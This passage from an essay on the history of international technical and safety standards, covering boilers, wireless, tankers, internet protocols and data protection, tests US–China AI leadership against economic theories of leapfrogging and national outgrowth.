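Britain was much slower to regulate boilers. In 1817 a Commons committee recommended inspections of boilers on passenger steamships, but the government rejected a bill to set a safety standard. Parliament regulated those ships only in the early 1850s, and it did not regulate factory boilers then, although recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Bartrip shows in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that in the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted the other was responsible for the problem. An Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion. The first British safety rules for factory boilers date from 1902.

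France set standards for steam boilers in 1823, before one had exploded there. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, thinks its backwardness made this easier. France had about two hundred steam engines, so a new standard would make few of them illegal, while Britain had thousands of boilers that owners would have had to rebuild or that Parliament would have had to exempt. French officials also hoped that their scientists could improve on British machines. From 1828 a formula fixed the minimum thickness of a boiler's plates:

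t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n its highest working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed plates 10.2 millimetres thick.

British factory owners thought such rules would soon be out of date. In 1854 a group of them in Manchester founded an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to keep the government out, and from 1859 insurance companies inspected boilers too. The insurers inspected each boiler up to five times a year, while French officials inspected once a year and only from the outside. In the 1860s about 2 in every 10,000 insured boilers in Britain exploded each year, compared with about 6 in every 10,000 of all boilers in both Britain and France.

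Fressoz credits the insurers with much of the fall in British explosions from the 1870s. Bartrip is more doubtful, because fewer than one boiler in five had independent inspection in 1870, and the owners who paid for it were probably the careful ones. This selection problem means we can't tell how much inspection helped. Stronger steel and better workmanship may also have contributed. France, the follower, had written a stricter rule on boiler thickness, but it gave up the rule in 1865 under pressure from industry and moved towards inspection by owners' associations, which was close to British practice.

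The United States regulated steamboats long before factories. In 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, Congress ordered inspections but gave the inspectors no criteria. Boat owners paid them five dollars a visit. A second law in 1852 created a federal inspection service, which licensed engineers and tested boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure.

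Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, measured explosions on western rivers relative to the distance people travelled. The rate fell by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and around 1850, as builders improved their boilers and pumps. The 1838 law made no measurable difference. After 1852 the rate dropped to a little over a third of the level the earlier trend predicted. The timing fits the new inspections well, though other changes in those years could have contributed.

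Nobody regulated American factory boilers in the same way, and they exploded far more often than European ones. Between 1882 and 1892, 20 of every 10,000 boilers exploded in the United States, compared with 4.9 in Britain, 4.8 in France and 2.2 in Germany. Fressoz attributes part of the difference to cheap boilers in remote sawmills.

The turning point was an explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905. Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908 and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers might now have to build a different boiler for each state. In 1911 the president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code. Volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies wrote it, under a chairman who had sat on the Massachusetts board. ASME's *Engineering History* gives 1915 as the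 code's publication year, though the first edition is dated 1914.

The society had no power to enforce the code, but state legislatures wrote it into law. ASME says that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted it, and more than a quarter of the manufacturers ASME accredits are outside the United States and Canada. By 1914 the United States led the world in factory productivity but had the worst record on boilers of the four countries, so it is hard to trace the code to technological leadership. The code owes more to the makers and users who sat together on the committee, as Yates and Murphy would expect, and to the states that threatened to set their own rules.

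### Electrical standards

The United States and Germany led in using electricity, but Britain became the home of international electrical standards. Delegates to a congress in St Louis in 1904 asked for a permanent commission to settle the terms and ratings of electrical machines. A motor's rated power depends on how hot its maker lets it run, so two makers could give the same motor different ratings. The British engineer R. E. B. Crompton organised a meeting in London in 1906, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) grew out of it. Lord Kelvin was its first president, and Charles le Maistre ran it from London for decades.

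The technological leaders still supplied much of the standards' technical content. In 1913 the IEC adopted a standard for the conductivity of copper that engineers still use, and it drew on measurements by the American Bureau of Standards. Britain contributed an office, a secretary and experience of running a standards body. Britain's role counts against the view that technological leadership or bargaining power decides who runs a standards body. It is less clear that London had much say over what the standards contained.

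The IEC also did little to change choices that countries had already built into their networks. North America had settled on alternating current at 60 cycles a second and most of Europe on 50, and both kept their systems. In 1986 the IEC published a design for a universal household plug. Brazil and South Africa adopted versions of it, but most countries had too many existing sockets to consider it. Countries could adopt common definitions at almost no cost, but switching to a common plug would have meant rewiring houses.

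### Wireless at sea

Guglielmo Marconi's company, based in London, led the world in wireless telegraphy around 1900. It leased its equipment to ships along with its own operators, and told the operators not to exchange messages with ships or shore stations using rival systems, except when a ship was in distress. The company had paid for its shore stations and saw no reason to let competitors use them. The policy also gave shipowners a strong reason to choose Marconi.

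Germany had rival inventors, and in 1903 its government pushed them into a single firm, Telefunken. According to a widely told account, Prince Heinrich of Prussia tried to send a message of thanks to President Roosevelt from a German liner in 1902, but the Marconi stations refused it. Germany invited eight other governments to Berlin in 1903. Most of them agreed that shore stations should accept messages from any ship, but Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, would not commit themselves.

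A larger conference met in Berlin in 1906, and 27 countries, including Britain and Italy, signed a treaty. It required shore stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. As concessions to Britain, the treaty let governments exempt particular stations and left the duty of ships to answer one another to a separate agreement. Only 21 countries signed that agreement, and Britain was not among them. The conference also adopted SOS, a German signal, for ships in distress.

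Marconi's lead was a weaker bargaining position than it seems. A ship crossing the Atlantic needed stations on both sides, and each government could decide who operated on its own shore. In 1904 Britain passed a law requiring a licence for every wireless station, so its government could overrule the company. Drezner's account fits the sequence well, since the 1903 conference achieved little while a great power objected and the 1906 treaty worked once Britain had signed. However, the treaty had been in force for almost four years before the American Senate approved it in April 1912.

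British cable companies kept far more of their freedom. Tworek and Müller, in *Introduction*, a survey of the history of international communications, report that the owners of undersea telegraph cables fought off price controls by arguing that cables were a natural monopoly. The telegraph union that governments founded in 1865 could not govern private cables. Tworek and Müller conclude that states have usually managed to agree on technical standards for communications but not on what people may send. Governments agreed to make wireless systems work together, but the cable firms' success suggests they were much less willing to tell a company what to charge.

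The sinking of the *Titanic* changed British policy. The nearest ship, the *Californian*, had one wireless operator, who had gone to bed. A conference in London in the summer of 1912 required ships to exchange messages whatever wireless equipment they used, and a safety convention of January 1914 obliged many ships to keep a constant wireless watch. The First World War prevented that convention from taking full effect.

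### Cars

In the late 1950s American factories made about half of the world's motor vehicles, and the United States was the largest market for them. But the safety rules that most of the world now follows began in Geneva, where a group of European countries signed an agreement in 1958 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. They agreed to write common rules for vehicle parts, starting with headlamps, and to let a part tested and approved in one country be sold in the others without a new test.

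The agreement solved a problem for European makers, who sold across many small markets with different rules. Each country could choose which regulations to apply, so joining committed it to little. In 1995 the members opened the agreement fully to countries outside Europe. Japan joined in 1998, and Australia, South Africa and South Korea soon followed. It now has more than fifty members, and other countries copy many of the rules without joining.

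Congress gave the United States its own car safety regulator in 1966, after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused the car industry of neglecting safety. The first federal standards took effect in 1968. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks them after they go on sale. Because it does not approve designs beforehand, it had no approvals to exchange with Europe and no way to accept European ones. In 1998 the United States and other countries signed a parallel agreement under which countries write joint rules but do not have to recognise one another's tests.

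American rules were not generally weaker. The 1968 standards required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars when many European countries did not. But the world's carmakers built separate versions for America instead of building every car to the American standard, so strict rules in a large market were not enough to make that standard universal. Until 1983, for instance, American rules allowed only headlamps whose bulb, reflector and lens formed one sealed unit. European makers fitted these to the cars they sent to America and their own design to the rest. American sales were large enough to cover the extra cost. Drezner's expectation of two rival standards fits this result better, although only Canada and a few other countries stayed close to the American one.

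Driving had also been getting safer for decades before the American rules arrived. In National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reprint, deaths per million vehicle-miles fell from 0.182 in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967 and 0.026 in 1987. As with steamboats, the rules don't account for the whole decline, but the earlier decline doesn't show that they had no effect.

### Tankers

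The United States had little technological lead in oil tankers by 1990. Japan and South Korea built most of the large ones, and many sailed under the flags of Liberia and Panama. But the United States was the world's largest importer of oil.

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of oil. When governments negotiated a pollution treaty in 1973, American delegates asked for double bottoms on tankers, so that a ship that scraped a rock would not lose its cargo, but the conference refused. The United States asked again in 1978, after a run of accidents in its waters, and accepted a weaker compromise on where to place ballast tanks.

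In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress acted without waiting for another conference. In August 1990 it required new tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls and set dates for retiring single-hulled ones. Shell announced that it would keep most of its own tankers away from American ports, mainly because the law also exposed owners to huge claims for damage, but the oil trade with the United States continued without much trouble.

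In March 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a double-hull rule for new tankers worldwide. The rule also allowed other designs that gave equal protection, including one that Japanese shipbuilders had developed. The United States did not accept these alternatives for ships using its ports.

The United States also had considerable bargaining power in 1973 and 1978, but Congress later stopped asking for other countries' consent, which changed what they would get if they refused. After 1990 they could have one double-hull rule or two sets of rules, and a single rule was cheaper for owners who might want to trade with America. Krasner's and Bradford's accounts both fit this case and are difficult to distinguish here.

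Under the American rule, owners could still send single-hulled tankers to Europe and Asia. Two single-hulled tankers broke up off Europe, the *Erika* off Brittany in 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002. The European Union then set its own earlier dates for retiring such ships and pressed the IMO to match them. The IMO largely did, so a large market had again acted alone first and the international body had followed.

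### Internet protocols

A protocol is a set of rules computers use to exchange data. In 1974 two Americans, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, published the design of what became TCP/IP, with Defense Department funding. It let separate networks pass data to one another without changing how they worked internally. The military's research network switched to it on 1 January 1983.

In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of protocols that any manufacturer could use and that was meant to become the official standard. European governments and telephone monopolies supported it, partly because they feared that IBM would otherwise set the standard alone. Americans also took part, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that could use OSI. It dropped the requirement in 1995, by which time TCP/IP had plainly won.

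TCP/IP won because it already worked. Universities received it with a popular version of Unix, its documents were free, and engineers tested proposals by running them. ISO's committees had to reconcile many national positions before anyone could build a product, and they charged for copies of the standard. Under Büthe and Mattli's theory, the Europeans should have had the advantage, because they had well-organised standards bodies and did well in the ISO committees. They got much of the standard they wanted, but few people used it.

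The case is also a problem for Drezner's claim that agreement among the great powers is sufficient. Europe and the United States both officially backed OSI, but the rest of the world ignored them. The American purchasing rule makes it hard for Drezner to answer that governments were content to leave the matter to private engineers.

The US government deliberately secured a dominant voice in satellite communications, which it never did for TCP/IP. According to Tworek and Müller, each member of the telegraph union's successor had one vote, so in the 1960s Washington promoted a separate organisation, Intelsat, which based each country's votes on how much international traffic it used.

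Security spread far more slowly than the protocols. The domain name system turns a web address into the number computers use, and its original design gave computers no way to check that an answer was genuine. Researchers understood the danger by 1990. The internet's engineers published a standard for signing the answers in 1997, but operators didn't sign the top level of the system until 2010. In 2020, the great majority of addresses ending in .com still had no signature. The same kind of committee wrote both the original standard and the signing standard, and Americans were prominent each time.

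### Personal data

American experts also supplied some of the earliest principles of data protection. In 1973 a government advisory committee recommended that people be able to find out what records an organisation kept about them, correct mistakes and prevent the records from being used for other purposes without their consent. Congress applied similar principles to federal agencies in 1974, but passed no general law for companies. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973.

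The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, turned the principles into voluntary guidelines in 1980, and the United States endorsed them. In 1995 the European Union made much the same principles binding on its members and restricted transfers of personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, added fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide sales.

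Well over a hundred countries now have data protection laws, and many resemble the European one, although American companies led the industry throughout. Europe had customers those companies would not give up and a regulator willing to block data transfers.

The evidence for Bradford's explanation is good but has gaps. The European Commission has formally declared data protection adequate in fewer than twenty countries, so most of the countries that copied the law did not get easier access to European data. Some of their legislators probably wanted a ready-made text from a respected source. Companies also responded differently. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would extend the main European rights to customers everywhere, but that year Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American company, which put them beyond the reach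 of the new law. Bradford's explanation allows for this, since separate versions of software are often cheap to make.

The American government did not adopt the European rule or organise a rival one. It negotiated special arrangements for transferring personal data from the European Union, whose highest court struck down two of them, in 2015 and 2020. A third took effect in 2023.

### How long the rules took

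The next table shows how long it took, once a problem was clear, to adopt the rule that spread. The starting points are debatable, and the rules in the last three rows are more about making systems work together than preventing harm.

| Rule | Problem plain by | Rule adopted | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers | 1867, when American engineers were already insuring against explosions | 1915 | 48 |
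| Collisions at sea | 1831, Commons committee | 1863 | 32 |
| Car safety | 1930, American road deaths pass 30,000 a year | 1958 | 28 |
| Double hulls | 1967, *Torrey Canyon* | 1992 | 25 |
| Personal data | 1973, American report and Swedish law | 1995 | 22 |
| Electrical standards | 1904, St Louis congress | 1913 | 9 |
| Internet protocols | 1974, TCP/IP design | 1983 | 9 |
| Wireless exchange | 1902, complaints about Marconi | 1906 | 4 |

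The median is 28 years for the first five rows and 9 for the last three, but the difference depends partly on the dates chosen. Electrical standards, for example, would have taken 31 years if counted from 1882, when the first central power stations opened.

Most of the delay in making safety rules came before the disaster that prompted a government to act. Congress passed its first steamboat law in 1838, within months of the *Moselle* explosion, and its double-hull law seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Massachusetts took three years after the Brockton disaster. Acting quickly did not guarantee a good rule, as the 1838 law had no measurable effect. Governments could also act before a disaster at home, as France did after hearing about explosions in Britain and America, when it still had few boilers to rebuild.

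### Scoring the explanations

In the table, "yes" means the explanation points to the country or group that wrote the rule, "part" means it accounts for some of the outcome, and "no" means it points to the wrong one. A dash means the explanation does not apply. The column on early drafters covers Rabitz's explanation.

| Case | Technological leader | Bargaining power | Great-power agreement | Strict market | One voice | Engineers' committees | Early drafters |
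|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rules, 1863 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Part |
| Boiler code, 1915 | Part | – | – | Part | No | Yes | – |
| Electrical standards, 1906 | No | No | Part | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Wireless treaty, 1906 | No | Part | Yes | – | – | No | No |
| Car safety, 1958 | No | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | – |
| Double hulls, 1990 | No | Yes | Part | Yes | – | No | No |
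| Internet protocols, 1983 | Yes | Part | No | – | No | Yes | – |
| Data protection, 1995 | No | Part | No | Yes | – | No | Part |

We can't tell from eight hand-picked cases how often leaders write the rules, and several of the scores are debatable. The wireless treaty, for example, counts against Rabitz only if we treat it as a strict rule, and Britain's exemptions weakened it. The pattern across the columns is more useful than the totals. The engineers' committee explanation fits electrical standards and internet protocols well but fits double hulls and personal data badly, while the reverse is true of the strict-market explanation.

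Whether a rule needs governments depends on who is harmed when someone ignores it. A firm that ignores a compatibility standard, such as a network protocol, cuts itself off from everyone else's customers, so engineers mainly have to agree on whose version to use. The Berlin treaty needed governments because Marconi, the largest firm, profited from incompatibility.

A shipowner who buys a single-hulled tanker saves money, while coastal residents bear most of the risk. The owner has no more reason to buy a double-hulled tanker when other owners do. Somebody has to ban the cheaper design, and a country can do this for any ship that needs its ports, whether or not it builds ships.

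A rule's purpose is a poor guide to how it will spread. Collision rules for ships exist for safety, but a captain who shows the wrong lights endangers his own ship, and countries adopted the rules of 1863 almost at once. Signatures for internet addresses are a technical standard, but they take effort to set up and mainly protect an address's visitors, and most owners have not added them. The boiler code began as a safety rule and spread partly because manufacturers wanted to build the same boiler for every US state.

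The technological leader clearly wrote the rules in two cases, the collision rules and the internet protocols, and other countries gained by following them. The leader did not write the rules on tankers or personal data, where compliance was costly and mostly benefited other people.

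## Whether AI fits the historical pattern

Governments treat AI as the next technological revolution, but scholars disagree about whether it is one. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) calls AI a revolutionary technology within the information revolution that began in 1971. Microprocessors, computers and software came first, the internet followed, and AI may be a third leap. AI depends on the internet and on powerful chips and, like them, mechanises mental work.

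Perez compares AI to plastics, which spread through nearly every industry from the 1930s. Plastics displaced many human skills and ruined several countries that exported natural materials, but she counts them as part of the age of oil and mass production. She likewise places electricity within the age of steel, because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel.

Dependence on older technology is weak evidence that AI isn't a new revolution, though. Ford's Model T needed the steel and machine tools of the previous age, and Perez still starts a new revolution with it. AI also has much of what her definition requires, including new products, a new infrastructure (data centres) and an input that is becoming very cheap. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* that the price of a token, the unit of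 text a model reads or writes, is falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

The timing is ambiguous too. Perez divides each revolution into two periods of 20 to 30 years, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who has followed her work since she lectured at IBM in 2005. The information revolution is now 55 years old, so a successor is nearly due. Perez thinks the current one has lasted unusually long because it has not yet changed our way of life as fully as earlier revolutions did.

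If AI is a later phase of information technology, the United States faces no transition yet, and its existing skills and firms should still be useful. If AI has begun a new revolution, the United States is the current leader in a fifth transition, and the leader kept its place in three of the first four.

Perez also thinks AI could be the forerunner of a sixth revolution, in biotechnology or other fields. One of her examples of a forerunner is Bessemer steel, which emerged in the age of steam. That precedent is a bad sign for the United States, because Bessemer steel came from Britain, which then lost its lead.

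Ding's theory applies whether AI belongs to an old technological revolution or a new one, since AI can be a general-purpose technology in either case. We can therefore test AI against the theories without settling that dispute.

### The best models

American companies lead in AI invention by months. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

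*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer comparison on a different index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 368, the highest of any public model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The true gap may be longer, because companies may reach a score privately before they release a model.

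The size of the gap also depends on the skill. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But in July the British and American government institutes that test AI gave it 32.2 per cent for hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the best American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In June the Chinese technology site Huxiu judged in *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) that Chinese models were close in short tasks but less reliable in long ones that use many tools, and expected them to need another one to two years to catch up on complex coding.

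China leads in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on Raschka's index, about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Huxiu reports that Chinese models made up about 41 per cent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

These models threaten the American leaders' profits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think that Kimi K3 and its Chinese rival GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's revenue to a yearly rate of more than $65 billion (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). If customers accept a slightly weaker model at a much lower price, the frontier companies will struggle to charge a premium. Williams suggests that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground for this reason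 (*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, 2026).

Cheap open models are a bigger problem for scholars who look for leading sectors than for Ding, because those scholars expect a leader to gain from monopoly profits. In Ding's account, cheap models help whichever country uses them most. American firms can download Kimi as easily as Chinese firms can, so China's lead in publishing open models doesn't by itself give it a lead in using them.

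### Chips, data centres and money

The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. That estimate comes from a database that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The Council adds that Chinese companies had trained almost all their models on American hardware.

China has since expanded its AI computing capacity quickly. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, reports official figures of 2,185 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) in June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year before. China had also opened its first cluster of 100,000 chips made entirely with domestic technology. The total does not measure how good the chips are or how much of the time they are in use.

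American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. The American figure has since reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global (2026). But the Chinese government spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025, so the twelve-to-one gap in private investment is a poor guide to total spending.

### Use by firms and the public

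The United States ranked 21st in AI use in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 per cent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in that quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France. The United States was still 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0 per cent, as ITHome reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

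Estimates of AI use in China differ by more than a factor of two. Microsoft put it at 15.4 per cent in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3 per cent in America, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The official China Internet Network Information Center put it at 36.5 per cent of the whole population in June 2025. A year later the same agency counted more than 700 million users, over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Microsoft infers use from Windows computers and adjusts for other devices, which is difficult in a country where many people use AI on their phones, while the Chinese agency reports to a government that wants high numbers.

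Figures for AI use in America vary as much. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that about 10 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, that 45 per cent paid for an AI subscription, and that about 40 per cent of workers used generative AI at work. These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. A comparison between countries is useful only if it measures the same thing in both, and few do.

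| Kind of leadership | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Notable models, Stanford's 2026 count | 50 | 30 |
| Invention | Best open-weight model, index score, December 2026 | 323 | 337 |
| Output | Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Use | Working-age people using AI, first half of 2025, by Microsoft's estimate | 26.3% | 15.4% |

Overall productivity, the last meaning of leadership, changes too slowly to show the effects of AI yet. China's income per head was still little more than a third of the American level in 2022.

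### The four conditions for leapfrogging

In the model of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, a follower can overtake a leader by adopting a technology that the leader's firms reject, if four conditions hold.

The model requires a large wage gap, and the gap between the United States and China is large. However, labour is the model's only input, while frontier AI also needs chips and electricity, so low wages help a Chinese developer less than they helped English cotton spinners. High wages may also speed up adoption, as Habakkuk argued about nineteenth-century machines. A subscription that costs $2,000 a year and saves a tenth of a worker's time pays for itself only if the worker costs more than $20,000 a year. An open model at $200 a year would lower that threshold to $2,000 and remove much of the American advantage.

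The historical pattern requires experienced producers to find the new technology unproductive at first. AI doesn't meet this condition in software, where the most experienced producers were among the first to use it. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded code to GitHub, its site for sharing code, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78 per cent more than a year earlier. Much of that code may be worth little, but American software firms didn't reject AI and leave it to poorer rivals.

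For the United States, the most important condition is that experience with the old technology must not help with the new one. Microsoft, Amazon and Google already ran large data centres, and many firms already kept their data there and could add AI without changing suppliers. Nvidia had spent more than fifteen years writing software that lets graphics chips do other calculations. Huxiu attributes the Western advantage partly to products that people use in their daily work, which give developers real tasks to learn from.

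China, like the United States, has experience in software and cloud computing. Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses, and Chinese companies have written software for a huge home market. The United States therefore has a smaller advantage over China than it had over Japan in the 1990s, when Japanese firms were short of software engineers. Its advantage over Europe, which has no cloud company as large as Alibaba's or Tencent's, is probably greater than its advantage over China. Some of this experience could also lose value if AI writes most of the code, because a country would then gain less from having many programmers.

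The model also assumes that experience stays inside the country. In AI, much of it leaks through published papers, open models and the answers that companies sell to anyone with an account. China's lag of about three months is hard to explain without these leaks. In Furukawa's version of the model, they let a follower country catch up, but it must make its own innovations to get ahead.

Finally, the new technology must eventually be substantially more productive than the old one. The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates of how much AI will raise national output, most of them over about ten years. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.9 to 1.6 per cent, and the highest, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, is 20 to 45 per cent. By one estimate, information technology had raised American output by about 14 per cent by 2009. If Acemoglu is right, a country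 could lead in AI without gaining much on its rivals.

The Council thinks the lowest estimates already look too low, because spending on AI raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. This comparison is mistaken, since building a data centre adds to national output even if nobody ever uses it, while Acemoglu was estimating the gains from using AI.

Only the condition about wages clearly holds for China. If China overtakes the United States in AI, it will probably do so by matching a leader that was investing heavily, which the 1993 model does not describe.

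### Newcomers with old money

Among firms, newcomers have done much better than one would expect from the argument for incumbents. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first, in 2022. Google's hesitation fits Reinganum's account of the cautious monopolist, because Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might replace.

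However, incumbents provided much of the newcomers' funding. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27 per cent of it by late 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. Some of this money returned to the investors, because the newcomers rent computers from them. An incumbent with a stake in its challenger gains even if the challenger takes its customers, so it has less reason to delay.

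China has a similar mixture. A hedge fund created DeepSeek, while Alibaba invested in Moonshot and also develops its own models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens in China. The newcomers in both countries are domestic, so they have changed which firms lead without moving the lead abroad.

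Existing profits also help explain why China leads in open models. A company that sells access to a closed model, such as Anthropic, would lose sales if it published the weights. Amazon can publish Ergo at a lower cost because it also earns money when customers run any model on its computers.

### Training and state programmes

Ding expects the lead to go to the country with the most engineers who can adapt AI to ordinary industries. China's education ministry approved the country's first university degrees in AI in 2019, and more than 500 universities have since opened one. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but that more of them worked in America than in China. Ding thinks such star researchers matter less than the people who install and maintain systems, but the figures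 show how much the American lead depends on immigration. In September 2025 the American government imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main visa for skilled workers.

In 2023 Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The government has since made spreading AI an explicit goal. In August 2025 it launched AI Plus, a programme to expand the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods and public services. Its target is for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

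By June 2026 more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers used AI, according to the People's Daily article *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The American figure is only 10 per cent, but it includes small firms, which are usually the slowest to adopt, and the Chinese figure leaves them out. Seow's warning about counting machines also applies here. A factory with one AI camera inspecting parts may count as an adopter, and local officials who must meet a target have a strong incentive to count it.

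Diffusion may therefore be China's best opportunity, because neither country is clearly ahead and the United States has no comparable national target. Countries can use AI widely without making the models, as the smaller countries at the top of Microsoft's ranking do. Those countries are too small to be great powers in Ding's sense, but France and Britain, which rank fifth and eighth, might gain more from AI than the countries that invent it.

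### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In every earlier revolution, the followers eventually caught up with the leader in at least some industries. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that AI could break this pattern, though he calls his conclusions speculative.

His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today more output doesn't quickly produce more workers. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, whose output would buy still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version the growth rate is k × Y, where Y is output and k is a constant. Output after t years is then

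Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size forever. Under Davidson's equation the larger one pulls away. Suppose country A starts with 60 per cent of world output, country B with the other 40, and k is 0.001, so that A grows by 6 per cent a year at first and B by 4:

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's share |
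|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation makes A's output infinite shortly before year 17, so it can apply only until land, energy or the limits of technology slow growth. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade is the first difficulty, because countries that trade with one another grow like one large economy. A United States with about 25 per cent of world output could not outgrow the other 75 per cent. To do that, a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give America about 70 per cent. The comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio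 of American output to everyone else's, since eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and eight times as much would be 8 to 3, or 73 per cent of world output.

On Maddison's estimates, Britain's rise was eightfold only if measured from around 1500. Its share of world output grew from 2.9 per cent in 1700 to 9 per cent in 1870, which multiplied the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by about 3.3. The same increase would bring the United States to 52 per cent, barely over the threshold. Britain's gain also took 170 years and later reversed. Davidson's stronger point is that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

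No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to build its own version of, for example, the Dutch industry that makes advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but thinks a country whose economy doubled every year would soon recover. A leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get favourable terms.

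Davidson takes diffusion most seriously. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's mere announcement of its first reasoning model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to build. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for instance, and the new robots would be made in Germany.

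The speed of copying matters more as growth gets faster. Suppose a follower's whole economy runs three months behind the leader's, roughly the present gap between Chinese and American AI models. If economies double every 30 years, as they have recently, the leader's economy is 0.6 per cent larger. With a doubling every year it is 19 per cent larger, and with a doubling every month it is eight times as large. A short lag is therefore good evidence against Davidson's scenario at present growth rates, but much weaker evidence if growth speeds up as he expects.

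Another objection is political. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the others behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25, so partners might refuse to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a group together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. That effort would conflict with American companies' interest in selling abroad and with many Americans' values.

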